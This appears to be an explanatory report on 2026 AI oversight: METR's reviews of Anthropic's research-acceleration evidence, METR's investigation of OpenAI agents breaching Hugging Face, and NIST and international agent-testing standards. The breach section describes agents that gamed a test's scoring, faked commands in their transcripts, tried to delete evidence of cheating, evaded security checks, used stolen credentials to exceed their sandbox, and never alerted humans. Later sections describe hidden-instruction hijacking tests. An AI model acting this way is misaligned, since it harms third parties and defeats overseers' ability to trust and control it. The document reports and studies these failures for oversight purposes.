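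Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were no longer hard enough to settle the first step, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met this threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Many of its criticisms concern the survey:

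- The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every employee had put the chance at 40%, the result would have looked the same as if every employee had put it at 1%.
- METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
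- Five employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. It did not do the same with employees who gave reassuring answers, so the follow-up could lower the estimate of risk but not raise it.

METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic's explanation was that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more sceptical of the model on reflection.

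Anthropic's argument also considered only full automation, a problem that a better survey would not have fixed. METR pointed out that AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the research direction. Progress could then become much faster and bring the same dangers, even though no researcher's job was fully automated. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. It thought this likely but lacked the expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to investigate it deeply.

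METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic did not have those months of public use to draw on when deciding whether to release the model. The review also did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model whose cyber skills AISI had reported on in April.

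### What Anthropic was expected to correct

METR began the review on 6 March and sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review. The original judged the report as it stood at the time, and the updated version allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

The most important correction concerned one of the five employees Anthropic had contacted. This person never directly answered whether the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that the employee "was clearly answering something different", but had still reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

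The other correction concerned the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe improvements to the scaffold. Anthropic left the word out of its report, which slightly overstated how reassuring the answers were. METR removed both objections from the updated version but still judged the evidence inadequate.

The missing response is a small fault, since one answer would not have settled the question. But a reader of the public report could not have found it. METR found it because it could question Anthropic and see the answers.

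For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also recommended tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as spending on AI research and improvements in the efficiency of algorithms. Under the pilot's terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it had let METR say publicly that one was under way. Anthropic did not veto the review or remove anything from it.

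### Measuring the pace of improvement

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied Anthropic's research directly instead of relying on the company's argument. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

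Anthropic also supplied forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received more access than it expected. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so its figures for them depend on Anthropic's records.

The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees gained access, so it could see progress inside the company even when there was a gap between public launches.

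In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of models. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the change look larger.

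Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, with progress at the same rate before and after it. Adding the unreleased internal models makes a lasting increase in that rate more plausible. It also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

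Using this index and other evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The news agency AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, leaving out the restriction to well-specified tasks. The restriction matters because models have made less progress on work that needs judgement.

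### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company's models can improve faster because it hires more people, buys more computers or has better ideas, so a faster pace does not by itself show that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 it attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with a rough guess of 80%.

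If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. On this simple reading, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). Both the doubling and the 80% are uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Employees reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which is consistent with its criticism of the February survey.

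Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that Anthropic's models improve 12 times as fast, because a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computers to run it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large a gain in researchers' speed could double the pace of progress. Cotra did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

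The calculation treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency with which the developer uses it. If each had contributed half of the old growth and training compute kept growing as before, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra allows for a speed-up of two to three times. Better methods require research labour and computers for experiments. If labour and computers matter equally and the supply of computers does not change, labour must increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times.

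Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the agreement only weakly supports either number. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumptions about labour and computers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that the amount of computing power available for experiments stayed constant. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone raises it by about 46%. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, compared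 with METR's figure of 80%.

METR's conclusion about training compute does not answer Tadepalli's objection, which is about the computers used for experiments. But an incentive to buy more computers is not evidence of how many Anthropic bought. The objection also depends on how AI's contribution is defined. If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI is indirectly responsible for some of the resulting progress.

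### What Anthropic had told the public in August

Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company added to its main software. Anthropic also wrote that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

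METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was consistent with its central estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR's own results vary so much with the method that 1.97 could not be distinguished from 2.03.

A factor of two mattered because Anthropic used it in its early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Both can be true because an early-warning threshold is meant to alert a company before the danger becomes high.

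### What readers can check

Because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, readers can check only part of the argument. They can compare the benchmark scores of released models, using Epoch's public index among other sources, and look for a change in the trend. They can also see how METR's estimate changes with the statistical method and compare its conclusions with Anthropic's public statements. But from the released models alone, they may not be able to tell a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

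Readers have to trust METR about most of the reasons for the 80% estimate. They also have to trust its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had to trust Anthropic for information about models that it did not test. Its independence helps it interpret that information, but it can't examine records that Anthropic never supplied.

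METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same data, which makes access to the evidence even more important. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

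Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. In October, Anthropic had given similar reasons for sharing information about compute and training with evaluators but not publishing it.

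The reason is plausible, since publishing a method for faster AI research could spread the acceleration that METR was investigating. Withholding the method would also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration influenced a particular redaction. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He also supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

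### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy, as revised in July 2026, sets two conditions for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises them, the first is that the company sees, or expects to see, capabilities improving twice as fast as they did at their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI's automation of research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, plausibly explains the difference.

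In early November Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. That reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR compared the current pace with one particular period. If that period was unusually slow for Anthropic, the pace could have doubled since then without being twice the fastest earlier rate.

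Cotra was giving a personal view of METR's results, not METR's position. The policy also counts an expected acceleration, so Anthropic could meet the threshold before its measured pace doubles.

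## METR's investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated the incident, although its risk assessments and reviews mostly concern harm that agents might do in the future. It published its account of the agents' behaviour on 26 August, based mainly on records that OpenAI supplied.

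### The attack

The agents were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym. Each had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a flag from it. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in its own sandbox. It had switched off its filters against dangerous cyber activity. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that in 30% to 40% of them, the specified flaw gives an agent no way to reach the flag. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages.

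On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and then ran their own code on the company's systems. They worked partly from a sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, which they had also hacked. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

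Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It disclosed the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, the news site ITPro reported. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were behind it. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he also praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but added that no company "working in secret" would solve AI safety alone.

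### Six days at OpenAI

In late July METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and investigate the most serious cases in depth, as The Decoder reported. On 29 July it agreed with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident. The investigation resulted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was a contractor. OpenAI provided free model use worth about $400,000.

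The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. The extra visits mattered because the first records were badly incomplete. OpenAI initially selected about 80 transcripts and later raised the number to about 285. To check what was missing, the investigators took a random sample of the agents' messages and searched the transcripts for the agents that had sent them. They found the senders of only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

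OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set of evidence. The final set consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' unedited written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. This time the investigators could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced each one. They learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, so an investigation that ended after two days would have missed it.

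The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their agreement limited them to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the agents had hacked other targets, or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

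OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except its general scope and terms. METR's private report had contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the main model. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

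### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. People had previously believed one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

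Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right answer to any task. They did not submit these answers because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a second check would examine their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not included that check, so the answers would have received full marks. The agents instead spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face resulted from that effort.

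The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent took over another's notes because it had the same task as the other and a larger budget, then handed out hundreds of assignments. Agents announced plans and gave others a chance to veto them, though in one case the others had only about 40 seconds to do so. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

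Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to help the rest. For example, one group sought to test whether crashing a target program would make the system load an easier version they had prepared. If the experiment failed, the agent that ran it would almost certainly fail its task. So "recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

Agents faked commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases METR found were small tests. The agents also tried to delete evidence of cheating from earlier in their transcripts, but METR found no sign that they succeeded by 13 July.

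Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified carrying on by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another agent, which had access to stolen email credentials, asked whether it could email a researcher to request data, and a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. The agent that objected had itself found the stolen Hugging Face credentials, so its scruples had not kept it out of the hacking.

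METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting the problem was not their task or that they had no way to report it, but they did not look for a way.

### Why they did it

The messages and commands show what the agents did, but METR had to infer their motives from written reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it, and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It classified the scoring program as the main interest of around 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main interest of roughly 30.

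METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring, whereas OpenAI said in July, according to The Decoder, that they had broken in to steal the test's solutions. The two motives overlap, since another agent's records could contain both a solution and clues about scoring. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, so the 60% and 30% figures are rough. But its explanation fits better with the fact that the agents could already generate the flags. If METR is right, hiding the answers more securely would not have removed the reason for the attack.

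METR also inferred that the agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". The agents' reasoning supports this, as some called it altruistic to share results that they would never benefit from. However, an OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, and they may also have treated other agents' requests as instructions. METR could not choose between these explanations because its agreement did not cover the agents' training.

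METR found that agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people, and it found only rare and weak evidence that they tried to hide from humans. They did fake commands to fool the automatic scorer, and they often tried to avoid automated security checks. Some agents also gave malicious changes to Hugging Face's software harmless-sounding descriptions, which could mislead a human reviewer whether or not the agent intended it.

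This finding is also less secure than METR's account of the messages. Quoted messages are easy to check against the record, but a claim that something hardly ever happened depends on a search that may have missed something. The investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. An early search for deception missed the faked commands. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis.

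### How OpenAI's account changed

On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, according to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). Eight days later, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI staff traced the breach's origins to 7 May (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI confirmed in its technical report, published on the same day as METR's, that agents had been using the software store to communicate in May. It now described the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to the news site CyberScoop.

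OpenAI also conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR's chronology includes several such signals. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the software store, and on 4 July agents used the store so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI paused some tests, switched to a clean copy of the store and restarted experiments on 7 July, but the agents were communicating again within a day.

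The two reports were published jointly, but they are only a limited check on each other. METR did not see OpenAI's report beforehand and had agreed not to assess OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies. It took some technical details of the intrusion from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines. METR's report is good evidence of how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, but it can't show whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack.

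Critics objected to OpenAI's control over the evidence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had needed OpenAI's consent. They called for a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR.

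METR's account supports the concern about relying on a company's consent. The investigators knew that a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI provided far more data than it had first offered. But OpenAI could have refused the second and third visits, and a body with legal powers would not have needed an invitation.

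### The Senate hearing

Chris Painter, METR's president, presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Senator Hawley chaired the hearing, titled "Rogue AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

Painter told the senators that the attack was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious attempt to cheat on the test. Painter also said the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, though nearly all the concealment METR found was aimed at automated systems, according to its report.

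*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) also addressed patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. METR's investigation had not examined whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, but other evidence suggests that it was. METR's four-company assessment, AISI's accident and the other developers' disclosures that summer all involved similar misbehaviour. But these cases can't show how common such misbehaviour is, because companies decide which incidents to disclose.

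METR's July proposal for recording and investigating incidents would help with this only if outsiders could see the results. Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many incidents publicly. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning readable to people. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their agents caused. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove fault.

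## Standards for testing and securing agents

A standard can influence many companies because it sets out an agreed method that any of them can follow. METR could describe what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but it could not make other companies run their agents differently. NIST has traditionally written standards and guidelines. AISI and an international network of government testers have also begun to publish guidance that applies to agents, though companies are not required to follow any of it.

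### How a voluntary standard comes about

NIST often begins with a request for information, a public call for written evidence about a problem. It may then hold workshops, publish a draft, take comments for a few weeks or months, and issue a final text. Most of these texts are guidelines. Formal standards normally come from industry and international standards bodies, whose members can adopt, change or ignore NIST's ideas.

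NIST's work on AI incidents shows how long standards can take to develop. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May, explains that under President Trump's AI Action Plan, NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and response plans would cover AI. NIST's agenda for the workshop includes a panel on who is responsible for what when agents are involved, with a speaker from Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into two months later.

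More than 400 people took part in the workshop, and NIST published a report on their views in November. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026; "SI" stands for super intelligence), future work includes updating the agency's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents. Nearly six months after the workshop, the process had produced a record of participants' views and a list of future tasks.

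A guideline can still matter without legal force. A customer can make it a condition of a contract, and a law can refer to it. It also gives security teams a ready-made checklist, and a company that ignored published advice will find an accident harder to explain. RAND describes four ways to get AI developers to follow security rules: government-enforced standards, government approval of developers for federal use, an industry group that certifies its members, and self-regulation with government help. NIST's work on agents is closest to the last of these. That approach is the easiest to start but has the least influence over companies that do not want to take part.

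### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, launched a programme for agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives three aims: that people adopt agents with confidence, that agents act securely for their users, and that agents from different companies can work together. The programme has three parts, which NIST calls pillars:

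- **Standards led by industry.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also promotes American leadership in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, such as those an agent needs to use a shop's ordering system. NIST looks for obstacles to shared protocols, and the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, pays for work on open-source ones.
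- **Research on security and identity.** NIST studies how an agent can prove what it is and whom it acts for. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it also develops security tests, partly so that customers can compare products.

The centre began with a request for information on agent security, with answers due by 9 March. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, a separate part of the agency, took comments until 2 April on a concept paper about agent identity and authorization. A concept paper, which comes before a draft guideline, sets out a problem and a possible approach. The centre also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI.

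NIST promised research and guidelines "in the months ahead". By early December, its AI news list included guidance on measurement and incidents, some of which applies to agents, but no finished guideline on agent identity. The list is incomplete, so one may exist. Still, the public record suggests that the programme had made more progress collecting comments than deciding how agents should identify themselves.

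### An agent with its own identity

Identity is who is acting, and authorization is what that person or program may do. Companies have long managed both for staff, but systems built for people don't work well for agents.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay the week's invoices. The quickest way is to let the agent use the employee's login. The agent can then open everything the employee can, including payroll files that it doesn't need. The payment system records every payment as the employee's, so an investigator can't tell which ones the agent made. To stop the agent, the company would have to lock out the employee as well.

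The company could instead give the agent its own credentials and have the employee delegate one task to it. The agent would carry a delegation token, a digital pass that the payment system can check. The token might let the agent act for this employee until six o'clock, read the invoices folder, and pay up to £500 to each supplier already on the company's list. For each payment, the system would record the agent, the employee and the approval.

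Suppose one invoice contains a hidden instruction to send £400 to a stranger's account. The agent may obey it, as agents often did in the American centre's hijacking tests, but the payment system would block the transfer because the account is not on the list. This protection does not depend on the model's judgement. However, it would not stop the agent from following a hidden instruction to pay a listed supplier £400 that the company doesn't owe.

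Delegation becomes harder when agents start other agents. If the accounts agent starts a second one to read the invoices, the second needs permission to read them but not to pay them. The record must also trace the second agent's actions back through the first agent to the employee, or nobody will be able to tell who authorised them.

Many companies would first have to find out which credentials their software already holds. At the May workshop, Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that handles customers' security incidents, advised companies to list these "non-human identities" before an incident occurs. Examples include service accounts, delegation tokens, and API keys, the secret codes that one program uses to access another. Saul also recommended working out in advance what a company can isolate without breaking its own services.

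All this helps a company control its own agents. It does less to protect people from agents that someone else runs, because a stolen login looks the same whoever uses it. OpenAI's agents used working credentials that one of them had found on the internet, and in AISI's July accident an agent made up people.

### Guidance on measurement

NIST has published several documents on how to test AI, some final and some still in draft. An early one, a draft called AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software runs and scores. It applies to agents as well as to models that only answer questions. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 and described its aim as valid, transparent and reproducible results. This means a test should measure what the evaluator claims it measures, and others should be able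 to see how it worked and repeat it. For an agent, that requires reporting the token limit, scaffold and tools along with the score. AISI, for example, lengthened one model's time horizon about sixfold just by raising the token limit.

AI 800-3, from early 2026, deals with statistics. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, it separates two quantities that evaluators often treat as one: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which estimates how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

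The margin of error on an agent's score can be much larger when the score is used to estimate performance on all tasks of a kind, rather than only on the tasks tested. Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks ten times. It has a 90% chance of success per attempt on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, so its score is about 50%. For an evaluator who cares only about these 100 tasks, the uncertainty comes from luck in individual attempts, and the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way. For an evaluator who treats the 100 tasks as a random sample of all tasks of this kind, the margin is about eight points, because another sample might include more of the hard ones.

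More attempts would barely help the second evaluator. With 100 attempts at each task, the margin for the tested tasks would shrink to about 0.6 points, but the margin for the wider population would stay at almost eight. Quadrupling the number of tasks to 400 would halve the margin for the wider population. Even that margin understates the uncertainty for most benchmarks, because their designers choose tasks that are convenient to run and score rather than sampling at random.

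NIST favours generalized linear mixed models for calculating such margins. These can estimate an AI model's ability and the variation in difficulty between tasks together, and can measure uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods if the evaluator sets them up correctly. They are closely related to the exam-scoring method that the centre used for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

AI 800-4 covers what happens after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted monitoring into six categories:

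- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its service stays reliable
- whether people can understand it and find it of good quality
- whether it withstands attack and misuse
- whether it follows the relevant rules
- what large-scale effects it has on people

Rao and colleagues give evaluation awareness as one reason for monitoring. They list noticing deceptive behaviour and keeping records across many connected computers among the unsolved problems, and they report that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods. Four of the eight authors had left NIST by the time it published the document.

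In August NIST added a draft framework meant to work across fields whose testing needs differ widely. It took comments on NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) until 6 October. (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.)

NIST's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801, 2026), concerns uplift, the extent to which AI improves people's performance at a task. Benchmarks can't measure uplift because they test the AI alone. In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give AI to one, and compare the results. If 30% of the people without AI complete a task and 45% of those with it do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. But with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about two points to 28, so the results of a study that size could hardly distinguish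 a trivial benefit from a very large one. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### The same tests in nine languages

Guidance on testing is only useful if different testers can apply it and get comparable results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, examined whether this is possible for agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. AISI led the part on cybersecurity. Singapore led the other part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, mainly to learn how to test agents.

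The testers took most of their tasks from public benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and Kenya contributed new ones on fraud. They translated the 156 tasks, along with the simulated tools the agents would use, from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to material with a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was harmless but easy to handle badly, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

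Two unnamed models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, acted as agents. People read the record of each attempt and marked it pass or fail. The larger model passed 46% of the time on average, with rates from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%, with rates from 14% to 35%. In an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, pass rates reached about 99% in some categories. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the gap is only weak evidence that models are less safe as agents.

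Safeguards were slightly stronger in English overall, but only because of the larger model's results. Small differences between languages are weak evidence because each model attempted each task only once per language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way when generalizing to similar tasks, not counting errors caused by bad translation.

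The low pass rates also reflect failures in which the agent caused no harm, such as refusing a harmless task or not managing to use its tools. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. Some agents passed because they copied a hidden instruction as if it were ordinary text, so they never had to decide whether to obey it. A more capable agent might recognise the instruction and follow it.

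The testers also had two other language models judge the same records. The larger judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In one case they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They also tended to pass an agent that had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, which the human markers counted as a failure. If a judge disagreed in 25% of cases and was more lenient each time, a true pass rate of 40% would appear as 65%.

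Human markers also sometimes judged the same record differently, and some tasks were ambiguous. For example, it was unclear whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. France tried simpler instructions for the judge, which no longer had to identify the type of task. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models generally passed more often, with one exception it could not explain.

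Seah and colleagues recommend that testers agree on ambiguous tasks before they start, and that they assess the agent's steps as well as the outcome. They also want more realistic tools. For example, a simulated version of GitHub did not accept the usual search commands, which caused errors and could reveal that it was a simulation.

### What the network has agreed

The network was launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are the United States and the nine that ran the joint exercise. In December 2025 the American centre hosted a meeting in San Diego, and on 13 February 2026 the network published a first list of agreed practices and open questions. NIST noted that many of these reflected the centre's work, including its draft on benchmarks. It added that the centre would keep advocating for American interests in the network, which may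 make the other members less willing to adopt its drafts.

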